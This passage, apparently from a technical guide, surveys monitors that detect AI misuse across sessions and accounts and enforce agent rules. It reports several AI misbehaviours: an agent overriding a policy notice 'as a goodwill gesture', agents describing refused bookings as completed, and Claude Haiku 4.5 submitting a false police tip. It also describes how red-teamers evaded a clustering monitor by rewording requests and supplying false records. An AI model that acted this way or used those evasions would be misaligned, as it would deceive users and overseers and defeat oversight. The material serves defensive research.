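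The test used simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. The buffer raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small classifier trained on similar requests, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B as the second model. A buffer therefore helps most when the model that reads it can reason about how the entries are connected.

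Large numbers of harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably. A buffer doesn't adjust for the length of a request history. The 30 most suspicious of 4,000 innocent requests will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40, so heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged unless the company corrects for the number of requests.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* found that reading a selected part of the records revealed more attacks than reading the full log. It also measured false alarms, using 14 benign cases that resemble attacks. A model wrongly flagged three of these cases when it read a buffer of 50 selected messages, seven when it read the full log, and nine when it judged each session separately. Selecting what to read therefore reduced false alarms as well, though 14 cases are very few.

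The methods also caught different attacks. On the harder set, the model with the full log found five attacks that the session-by-session judge missed. It missed six that the judge found, because ordinary sessions outnumbered the revealing ones. The two methods and the buffer together caught 21 of the 26 attacks, two more than the buffer caught alone.

### Capability lists and running summaries

A monitor can also record what a user has obtained instead of storing requests. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts from a list of capabilities that experts consider necessary for particular kinds of harm. After each session, a model reads the assistant's answers and marks which capabilities the user gained, as a row of zeros and ones. The monitor combines the rows into one record, which has a one wherever any session had a one. If one session gives 1000, the next 0010 and a third 1000 again,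 the user's record is 1010. The monitor raises an alarm when the record covers a set share of the capabilities needed for any one kind of harm.

On 336 test histories, this method found 75.0% of the attacks. A buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages found 72.0%, and judging each session separately found 44.6%. Most of the gain came from looking across sessions, and the choice between a list and a buffer made little difference. When 25 copies of one session were added to the history, the buffer's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while the list's fell only from 73% to 66%. With 5 to 15 copies, the two performed about equally or the buffer did better.

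Entries in the record are permanent, so repetition can't erase them. This becomes a disadvantage over time, because a web developer who builds login pages, writes email software and registers domains will, over several years, accumulate entries for many components of a fraud. An expiry date for each entry would help, as it does for the approvals in R1, but it would also remove the older entries of someone who spreads misuse over a long period. The list also covers only harms that somebody has already broken down into parts.

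*NEXUS* (2026) uses even simpler records within a session: which data the agent has exposed, which permissions it has collected, how many unsafe attempts it has made and how much it has spent. In a test, the monitor caught all 95 unsafe sessions with these records and none without them. It raised no false alarms on 25 legitimate sessions. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, and the four records closely match the kinds of misuse in them, so the monitor would probably do worse on real sessions.

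Running summaries compress the history more freely. *DeepContext* (2026) carries a vector of 2,048 numbers from turn to turn and updates it with each message, so the monitor's memory has a fixed size. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares a summary of the conversation so far with the user's original intention:

drift = 1 − cos(vector of the first intention, vector of the current summary)

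The drift is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. High drift is a sensible warning sign for a single task. It would mean little for the purchasing agent, since a month of buying furniture, chasing deliveries and disputing invoices drifts a long way from the first instruction without any misuse. A vector is also hard to check. An investigator can read the 30 requests in a buffer but can't tell from a vector's 2,048 numbers why a user came under suspicion.

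### Grouping activity from many accounts

All these methods need one stable user identity. If a harmful task is split among ten accounts, each account has its own W, its own buffer and a tenth of the evidence. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor therefore groups requests by content, regardless of account. It relies on the researchers' observation that the parts of one harmful task tend to share traces of their common purpose, even when each part looks ordinary.

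The monitor uses embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar vectors. It keeps a set of clusters, each with a centre and a store of suspicious requests. For every new request it takes these steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The software turns the request and its context into an embedding and compares it with the centre of every cluster.
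3. If even the nearest centre is too different, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, whose centre moves slightly towards it.
4. The software adds the request and its score to the cluster's store and removes duplicates.
5. It checks whether the new request is suspicious enough for review, or whether the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions.
6. If neither is true, the software allows the request. If either is true, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

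For the cluster test in step 5, the software adds up the highest scores in the store and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose it adds the top three and the threshold is 1.2. Requests from three accounts with scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 total 1.35 and lead to a review, though none would attract attention alone. Like CUSUM, the test adds up weak evidence. It also requires a minimum number of earlier requests above a certain score, so one very suspicious request can't make up the whole total.

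Comparing each new request with cluster centres makes the method fast enough for live use. With 100,000 earlier transcripts grouped into 1,000 clusters, the monitor makes 1,000 comparisons per request. Searching every transcript would take 100,000 comparisons, and rebuilding all the clusters would take roughly 10 billion.

### Results with ten and a hundred times more benign traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues mixed conversations from 50 harmful cybersecurity tasks, each divided among several agents, into ordinary traffic from coding and web-browsing agents. They ran the test with ten times and a hundred times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, and repeated it five times with fresh benign traffic. In one example, they hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 benign ones. The standard and clustering monitors both used GPT-4.1-mini and the same safety instructions.

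A campaign (one harmful task with all its parts) counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of benign conversations with at least one refusal.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
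| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, more sensitive setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, more sensitive setting | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Brown and colleagues write that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. At 1.47% it is still about 11 percentage points, but both monitors catch far fewer campaigns, partly because that setting allows fewer false positives. The gain is clearer in the bottom two rows, where clustering refuses about half as many innocent conversations for the same share of campaigns caught.

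The number of innocent users affected is still large. At a rate of 1.47%, about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations contain a refusal, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations in the whole stream. At 4.30%, the number is about 1,170. Every setting in the table also exceeds the 1% limit that Sun and colleagues set, although they counted requests rather than conversations.

Clustering also caught campaigns sooner. With a hundred times more benign traffic, it cut the delay by nearly a third, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, with each missed campaign counted at its full length. An attacker can still do a lot of damage in 25 steps. Response time stayed close to the standard monitor's for about 99% of requests, because only a small fraction went to the language model for review.

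The traffic was simulated, and the harmful tasks all came from one attack program and from exercises that test security skills. The traces of ordinary coding and browsing probably include few security professionals, who are the users most likely to end up in a suspicious cluster, so a real service could see more false positives. GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might improve both monitors.

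### Two weaknesses and their repairs

Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months trying to defeat it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They found two weaknesses that led to changes.

The first was that related activity could end up in neighbouring clusters if it used different vocabulary, leaving each cluster with too little evidence to trigger a review. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare a request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. If the evidence in the earlier example had split into totals of 0.85 and 0.5, neither would reach the threshold of 1.2, but a review that draws on both clusters would include all three requests.

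The second weakness was that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's store for too long and caused false alarms. A half-suspicious request from one user could count against the next person who asked about the same subject. The researchers now remove duplicates and show the reviewing model only the most suspicious of the remaining entries. This keeps weak entries out of the review as long as stronger ones are available. However, the published algorithm doesn't delete entries because of their age, so an old entry with a high suspicion score can still affect new users. A time limit, like the 24 hours in R1, would be a natural addition.

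Attackers who tried to talk the model out of its safety rules tended to reuse variants of the same attempt under new identities. The exercise also had the unexpected benefit of gathering these variants in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, its flagging rate rose early on and then levelled off, so the extra evidence came from the other sessions. The monitor also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false records.

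### What AI companies do in 2026

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate monitors for inputs and outputs as standard for frontier models. Most published examples of joining evidence across accounts involve human investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, several criminal operators appeared to work separately with their own tools, but investigators concluded from their approaches and aims that they belonged to one operation.

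*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic also gives actors a risk score from 0 to 100, based on their combined activity in the Claude app, Claude Code and the developer interface. The score adds three parts: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, which makes the result zero if any one of them is missing. Anthropic adds them so that somebody who has built working malicious software still gets a substantial score before any victim is known.

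The researchers applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The 2025 espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 kinds of technique, fewer than several low-risk actors. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The group stood out for how it connected the steps, which counts against relying on a capability list alone. But because every account was already banned, the study can't show how well the score separates misusers from ordinary customers.

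Anthropic blocks prohibited activity in live traffic at the level of single requests on its most capable models. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that signals for detecting misuse across many autonomous steps were still in development.

### Cost, privacy and innocent users

A common objection to these monitors is that they cost too much. Storage is rarely the problem. If a request takes 2 kilobytes of text and each number in a summary vector takes 4 bytes, a service with a million users would need roughly:

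| What the monitor keeps for each user | Per user | One million users |
|---|---|---|
| The number W | 8 bytes | 8 MB |
| A list of 100 capabilities | 13 bytes | 13 MB |
| A vector of 2,048 numbers | 8 kB | 8 GB |
| The 30 most suspicious requests | 60 kB | 60 GB |
| The last 100 requests | 200 kB | 200 GB |

Scoring every request is the larger burden, because a second language model that reads all traffic adds delay and computation. Small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity add much less of both. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that its classifier reduced output speed by only 0.6% when it ran on one additional processor. The classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and a language model that read the text detected 72.7%, when both were set to flag at most 5% of benign records. The classifier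 doesn't connect sessions itself, but it could supply the scores for CUSUM or for the first step of the clustering monitor.

Sorting a buffer by suspicion can add computation. A language model can reuse earlier calculations if the beginning of its input stays the same, but re-sorting keeps changing the beginning. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, the 50-message buffer scored 0.44 for stability, on a scale where 1 means no reordering. Reviewing only occasionally, as the clustering monitor does, reduces the extra computation.

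Privacy is a harder problem, because a buffer keeps the requests that a user would least like a stranger to read, and the clustering monitor shows a model one customer's text while the model judges another's. A company can keep less by storing only W and deleting the conversations on schedule. But if W then crosses the threshold, nobody can check whether the sessions behind it were innocent, and the user has no evidence to dispute. A reasonable compromise is to keep W for every user, but to keep text only for users whose W is above a lower warning level, and only for a limited time. The company would lose the text of the earliest sessions in a slow campaign, but it would hold no text from most of its users.

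The most serious objection for the people affected is that the monitor may link innocent users to somebody else's misuse. Students on the same security course send similar requests from different accounts, as do colleagues at a firm that tests its clients' defences. Their requests fall into one cluster, and the proof about unlinkable accounts implies that no analysis of the text can establish whether they are acting together for a harmful purpose. Even the instructions for Brown and colleagues' reviewing model include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

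The damage is limited because being in a cluster only leads to a review, and the clustering monitor's verdict applies only to the current request, whereas the 2025 buffer monitor refuses everything the flagged user sends afterwards. Companies can also identify legitimate specialists in advance. Anthropic's verification programme, for example, lets defenders keep using its models for work that attackers also do. Verification helps established firms more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove what they do.

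Linking sessions accurately doesn't remove the problem either, because an account's history may contain another person's actions. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that added up evidence by account would have attributed all of this activity to the company. Once the company has replaced the key, staff should be able to remove those three weeks from its record. If the monitor has stored each session's score with its date, it can easily recalculate W without them. If it has stored only the latest W, staff must either keep a value raised by the criminals' activity or reset W to zero, which also erases any genuine evidence from before the theft.

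## What to do when the monitor reports a violation

A verdict changes nothing until software or a person acts on it. On day 9, the monitor for R2 finds that the purchasing agent's next payment would bring a supplier's seven-day total to 11,000 euros. The company can respond in five ways:

- Log the verdict for somebody to read later.
- Show the agent the relevant state: "paid to this supplier in the last 7 days: 7,500 euros".
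- Instruct the agent: "do not make this payment until after 09:10 on day 11", when the first payment of 4,000 euros leaves the seven-day window.
- Refuse the payment, so that the payment tool never runs.
- Pause the payment, or the whole agent, until a person decides.

Logging a violation is useful even if the monitor checks the events hours later, but to prevent one, the monitor has to finish checking the tool call before it runs. Refusing the call or pausing the agent also works without the agent's cooperation, unlike showing the agent the violation or instructing it to respond.

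### Why a refusal cannot make a duty happen

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety rules, because they can't predict what the program will do later. If the program would break the rule by ending now, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope of a later repair, since the program might halt first. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. The monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

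R3's 72-hour deadline makes it a safety rule, but the monitor still can't enforce it by refusing actions because, as Schneider points out, "the passage of time cannot be stopped". *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce a rule by refusal only if every breach happens at an event it can prevent. It can therefore enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because that breach happens when the clock ticks.

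The monitor can hold back the payment that would break R1 and R2, and the email that would break R4. R3 breaks at 10:00 on day 15, when the deadline for revoking the delivery firm's login passes. Stopping the agent would make that breach more likely, since nobody else is due to revoke the login. The monitor could prevent a breach of R3 by refusing every request to create a login, but then the agent could no longer arrange deliveries that need one.

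*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes more powerful monitors. A suppression automaton can skip a single action and let the program carry on, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of behaviour that was already acceptable. In one example, which closely resembles R3, a program that acquires a resource must release it by a fixed point. A monitor that can insert actions could itself revoke the login.

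The monitor's ability to cause a missing event depends on the surrounding system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls an event "causable" if the enforcing software can make it happen, such as deleting personal data through an interface to the database. For R3, the login service would have to give the monitor its own right to revoke. This remedy doesn't work for every missing event. For R1, the monitor could write an approval into the log, but it would be forging a manager's decision. It can instead hold the payment, ask the manager, and release the payment if the approval arrives.

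Inserting an action to enforce one rule can also break another. Monitors that only stop a program can be combined and will together enforce all their rules, but *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that this does not hold for enforcement in general. For example, an automatic revocation on day 15 would satisfy R3 but break a rule that logins must stay live for at least five days.

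For the delivery firm's login, the company could set up three steps:

1. At 10:00 on day 14, the monitor reminds the agent that the login is still live.
2. At 16:00 that day, it alerts a person on call, who can contact the delivery firm.
3. At 09:00 on day 15, it revokes the login itself, which leaves an hour to retry if the service is down.

Waiting until the last hour keeps the monitor transparent, because it acts only when the agent has almost run out of time. If the login service can issue logins that expire after 72 hours, the company needs the last step only to check that the expiry worked.

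### Four ways to give an agent its state

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much these choices matter. Their simulated agent carried out a procurement project while a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and occasionally mentioned finished work. The agent had to perform each eligible step exactly once, unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. A run succeeded only if it contained no errors.

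The researchers kept the model and tasks the same and changed only how they told the agent the state of the task. The agent received the plain transcript, an accurate checklist, an instruction at each turn (such as "already done"), or the instruction plus a gate that refused wrong actions. The software behind the instructions and the gate marked a step as done only when it had a receipt for that step, regardless of what the agent said.

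With Qwen3-235B and ten-step projects, the success rates over 128 runs were:

| What the agent received | Main scoring | Lenient scoring | Main scoring, model reasons at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Instructions | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Instructions and gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The main scoring counted a step as performed whenever the agent wrote its booking code with a new order number, even in a sentence declining to do the work. The lenient scoring excluded such cases, which raised the checklist's result considerably and left the difference between instructions and the gate no longer significant. Reasoning also narrowed the gaps. So the case for showing the agent its state is stronger than it looks from the figure of 0.55, at least for agents that reason before they act.

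In one run, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again under a new order number. The agent acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, but still booked the certificate a second time. An instruction saying that the step was already done prevented the error. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt cut success from 0.84 to 0.39. Stronger models also followed instructions more often. In one set of tests, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the instructions not to act, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them.

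The gate works without the agent's obedience, but it depends on accurate records. When the researchers corrupted its records about 0.8 times per run, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72, and at 6.5 corruptions per run it fell to 0.06. Most of the gate's remaining errors were steps the agent should have performed but didn't, which the gate can't fix by refusing actions. About half of these happened because the gate had wrongly marked an eligible step as blocked.

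The agent also has to be notified of a refusal immediately. With the smaller model, the agent's replies described 70 of 86 refused bookings as completed, because the notice didn't arrive until the next turn. When the notice arrived in the same turn, the replies described none of 89 refused bookings as completed. Without a same-turn notice, the purchasing agent could tell a supplier that a payment was on its way after the monitor had stopped it.

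### A gain on airline tasks and a loss on PM-Bench

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two existing benchmarks. They turned the written policy for the airline tasks in τ²-bench into 16 rules on matters such as who may cancel a booking. PM-Bench simulates a week in 80 steps and tests whether an agent notices when it is time to do a planned task. Its score accounts for both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time.

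| Benchmark and model | No added state | State shown | Instruction or notice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Qwen3-235B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| PM-Bench, Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| PM-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

On the airline tasks, the gate raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over the unguarded agent (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). The unguarded agent made 26 forbidden changes and the gated agent made none. Showing the state achieved nearly the same success rate as the gate, but 4 forbidden changes still went through. The notice refused a forbidden change once but allowed it if the agent repeated it, and 8 went through that way. In one case, the agent overrode the notice "as a goodwill gesture" after the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation. For a rule about money, the difference in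 forbidden changes matters more than the similar success rates.

The gate made no significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B on the airline tasks, because only 7 of its 200 runs without the gate contained a violation that the rules could catch. Most of the model's mistakes were permitted changes with wrong details, such as the wrong flight.

The airline gate could check a database to decide whether to block an action. On PM-Bench, a model had to judge from a short text whether a task was due, and the gate enforced that judgement. With Qwen3.6-35B, the model recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate blocked about 22 of the agent's choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. When the gate blocked only tasks that its records listed as finished or cancelled, the score recovered from 0.55 to 0.66.

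R1 and R2 resemble the airline rules because approvals and payments are recorded facts. R4 is more like PM-Bench when a model has to judge whether reworded text contains customer data. The comparison is indirect because the study excluded budgets, expiry times and work spread over several sessions, which all matter for the purchasing agent.

### Agent-C: checking a tool call as the model writes it

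A gate usually waits for a complete tool call, but Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, intervenes while the model is choosing the call. One of its rules for a shop's customer-service agent requires the agent to look up the customer by email before reading an order's details. The lookup must succeed, the order must exist, and the customer found must own the order. The last condition prevents a customer who has identified themselves correctly from reading somebody else's order.

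For models whose word probabilities it can access, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, the model rewrites only that argument.
2. Agent-C reads any facts the rule needs from the tools, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic. A solver called Z3 then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules.
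4. If one could, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error that the model can read at its next step.

Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new call instead. This uses more text and, in a comparison on Qwen3-8B, lowered the share of shop tasks completed from 42% to 37%, though the agent still followed every rule.

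The main tests used customer-service tasks from τ-bench. A task counted as completed only if the agent also kept the policy:

| Tasks and model | Runs that kept the policy, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Shop, GPT-5 | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
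| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a forbidden action in 5 of them without Agent-C and in none with it. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, an earlier system called AgentSpec completed more tasks within the policy than Agent-C did (38.7%), although only 79.3% of AgentSpec's runs followed the policy. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C's checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

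Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the rules will still comply after any call that Agent-C allows. The guarantee covers only the written rules and the trace that Agent-C receives. In Agent-C's formal description, the trace starts empty and ends when the agent gives its final reply. Used this way to monitor the purchasing agent, Agent-C would make the same errors as any monitor that restarts with no record of earlier events, unless the company loaded those events first.

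The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so it would not cover a case where a manager withdraws an approval between the check and the payment. In the tests, the agent itself called the tool that recorded a user's consent, so Agent-C would find the trace compliant even if the agent had never asked the user.

Agent-C can also express required actions, such as closing every file the agent opens. If the model finishes with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the file stays open, just as the delivery firm's login would stay open.

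### Choosing a response for each rule

The right response depends on whether the company can undo the violation, how much harm stopping the agent by mistake would do, and how much time there is to decide.

| Rule | Can the company undo a breach? | Cost of a false stop | Time to decide | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Only if the bank or the payee returns the money | A late payment, usually by hours | Until the invoice is due | Hold the payment and ask a manager |
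| R2 | Same as R1 | A payment delayed by up to a week | Until the invoice is due | Refuse, and tell the agent when the payment would fit the limit |
| R3 | It can close the login, but not undo any misuse | A delivery firm locked out early | 72 hours | Remind, alert a person, then revoke automatically |
| R4 | No, once the recipient has the data | A delayed email | Minutes to hours | Hold the email until a person has checked the file |

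A change that satisfies one rule can violate another. If the agent postpones the supplier's third payment from day 9 to day 11 to satisfy R2, the approval it received for day 9 will have expired, and R1 will require a new one. The refusal message should include this, or the agent will wait two days and be refused again.

A simple calculation helps when the verdict is uncertain, as it often is for R4. Let p be the probability that the email really breaks the rule, h the cost of the breach and c the cost of holding a harmless email. Holding it is worthwhile if

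p × h > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c ÷ (c + h).

Suppose a leak would cost a company 50,000 euros (h), and holding a harmless email costs 20 euros in staff time and delay (c). The threshold is then 20 ÷ 50,020, or about 0.04%, so even a weak suspicion justifies a hold. But staff who have to check hundreds of harmless emails a day may start approving them unread, so c should rise with the number of holds. If the monitor flags a routine document, the company might only log the verdict, because h is small.

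A stop also needs an appeal process. The gate in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no way to escalate a refusal, so a wrong record could block correct work. For R1 and R2, the person who receives the appeal should see the payments and approvals behind the verdict. If that person allows an exception, the monitor should record it as a new event with its own scope and expiry, and leave the earlier history unchanged.

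### Other obligations during a pause

Pausing the whole agent can cause new violations, because its other obligations continue. Suppose the monitor flags a suspicious email at 18:00 on day 13, the company pauses the agent, and a reviewer clears the email at 12:00 on day 15. Only the agent was due to revoke the delivery firm's login, and it missed the 10:00 deadline that morning because it was paused. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a monitor that treats a missed deadline as final, so revoking the login at noon would not repair the breach.

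The pause affects each rule differently. A manager's approval given at 17:00 on day 13 expires at 17:00 on day 14, so the agent needs a new one when it resumes. Old payments keep dropping out of R2's window, which leaves more room for new ones. R4's records don't change.

Pausing only part of the agent's work avoids much of the trouble a full pause causes. If the suspicion concerns one email, the company can block the email tool and leave the agent able to revoke logins. But if an attacker may be controlling the agent, the company has to remove all the agent's permissions. Before a full pause, the software should list every pending obligation with its deadline and reassign each one. The monitor can take over revoking logins. Invoices that fall due during the pause should go to a member of staff, because someone has to judge whether the supplier has delivered before the company pays.

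When the agent resumes, the monitor has to process the missed events before it allows any new action. A soft reset then lets the monitor report later breaches of a rule that already has a final verdict. The agent also needs a record of what others did in its absence, or it may pay an invoice that staff have already paid. If nobody took over the login, a contract like those in ContrAgent could assume that the agent is running, so the agent would not be blamed for the missed deadline. Because the login would still be live, somebody would have to revoke it.

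## Measuring a monitor without episodes

Before a company lets a monitor hold payments or pause an agent, it needs to know how often the monitor is wrong and how quickly it detects a real breach. Developers often report accuracy per session, the share of sessions that the monitor classifies correctly. For an agent that works for a month, this figure can be high even if the monitor is almost useless.

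Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and the purchasing agent has 40 sessions a day. That makes 1,200 sessions in 30 days, and 12 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999994.

Almost every well-behaved agent would come under suspicion within a month. To keep a well-behaved agent's chance of this at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one session in 119,000.

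The rate of false alarms per session also depends on how the software divides the agent's work into sessions. Twelve false alarms in a month of 1,200 sessions is a rate of 1%. If the software split the same work into 2,400 sessions, each half as long, the same twelve alarms would be a rate of 0.5%, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

Breaches are even harder to assign to sessions. The R2 breach spans three payments on different days, and the R3 breach happens when 72 hours run out, perhaps while no session is open. If we assigned the month's three breaches to one session each, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 1,197 of the 1,200 sessions, an accuracy of 99.75%.

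### Errors that share a cause

The average is 12 false alarms per agent whether or not the errors are independent, but if they aren't, an agent may no longer be nearly certain to have one. Suppose one agent in 100 does unusual but legitimate work that sets off the monitor in every session, and the other 99 never set it off. The rate is still 1% per session and the average is still 12 per agent, but only 1% of agents ever have a false alarm, and each of those has 1,200.

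Real monitors fall somewhere between these extremes. A supplier with oddly worded invoices can trigger an alarm every time it writes. A monitor that keeps a suspicion score from session to session also keeps its mistakes, so one misread message can push several later sessions over the threshold.

Missed breaches can also share a cause. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful step, it will miss five in a row about 3% of the time. But if it misses steps because the log records one tool under the wrong type, it will miss all five whenever the agent uses that tool for all of them. A company should therefore measure errors over whole agent-months instead of multiplying per-session error rates.

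### Measures for continuous work

The following measures don't require anyone to decide where an episode begins or ends:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per agent-day | False alarms ÷ days of monitored agent activity | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 |
| Average time between false alarms | Days of monitored activity ÷ false alarms | 2.5 days |
| Detection delay in time | Time of the alarm − start of the violation | Login overdue at 10:00, alarm at 10:05: 5 minutes |
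| Detection delay in harmful steps | Harmful steps completed before the alarm | Two restricted files sent before the alarm: 2 |
| Share of obligations still pending | Pending obligations ÷ all obligations triggered | 5 of 40 logins: 12.5% |
| Errors after a boundary | Errors per hour soon after a boundary, compared with other hours | See below |

At a rate of 0.4 false alarms per agent-day, a company with 500 agents would get 200 false alarms a day. Staff can close many of them together if they share a cause, so the company should count distinct causes as well as alarms.

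A short test with no false alarms is weak evidence that a monitor rarely raises them. If false alarms arrive independently and a test of N agent-days produces none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ N per agent-day, with 95% confidence. Showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 agent-days therefore takes about 300 agent-days with no false alarms, such as ten agents running for a month. It takes longer if false alarms come in clusters.

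To measure detection delay, a company needs a rule for counting breaches that the monitor never catches. If the company leaves them out, a monitor that immediately catches the most obvious breach and misses all the others has an average delay of zero. Brown and colleagues, who built the clustering monitor, use the full length of a missed attack as its delay. This penalises misses, but a missed attack of 200 steps counts 20 times as much as one of ten steps. A company can avoid both problems by reporting the share of breaches caught within fixed limits, such as one hour or three harmful steps.

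Some harmful steps also do more damage than others, so Brown and colleagues recorded which stage an attack had reached when a standard monitor detected it. When the attacker split the work within a single conversation, the monitor detected the attack, on average, while the attacker was still gaining access. An attack spread over separate accounts could complete essentially all its stages before the monitor detected it.

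Pending obligations are neither successes nor failures. Suppose the agent creates 40 logins in a month, revokes 33 on time and leaves two active past their deadlines, while five are still within their 72 hours when the month ends. The breach rate is 2 of 35 settled obligations, or 5.7%. Counting the five as successes would lower it to 5% without any evidence that the agent will revoke them. A pending share that keeps rising can also be a sign of a fault in the log, such as revocations that the recorder no longer captures. A simple program can find errors in the monitor, such as a login it still lists as pending after 80 hours.

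Suppose 18 of 24 false alarms in a month come within two hours of a monitor restart, and those hours make up a tenth of the month. The error rate is then 27 times as high after a restart as at other times, which suggests that the monitor is losing state. The length of time to count after a restart depends on the rule, because a lost record of an approval can cause errors for 24 hours and a lost record of a payment can cause them for seven days. If an agent wakes every half hour, all its work happens shortly after some boundary, so the company has to compare kinds of boundary instead, such as restarts that reload the monitor and those that don't.

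### A false police tip and a 72-day delay

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

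The detection delay was 72 days, and the police heard about the incident nine days after that. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Measured in harmful steps, the delay was one submitted form, which is the best possible result for a monitor that checks actions only afterwards. This count shows that the model did not send a stream of false tips in this case, but it doesn't reflect the 72 days during which one tip could have misled investigators.

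It did not mislead them, because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Fast detection played no part in that outcome, so a company shouldn't judge its monitor by how much damage an incident causes.

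It is also unclear when a violation starts in a case like this. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid the model from sending in forms. A monitor that checked exactly those instructions might have raised no alarm, however good its memory. The 72 days may therefore include the time people took to realise that a rule was missing. A company should count such cases separately from breaches of written rules, because a better monitor would not fix them.

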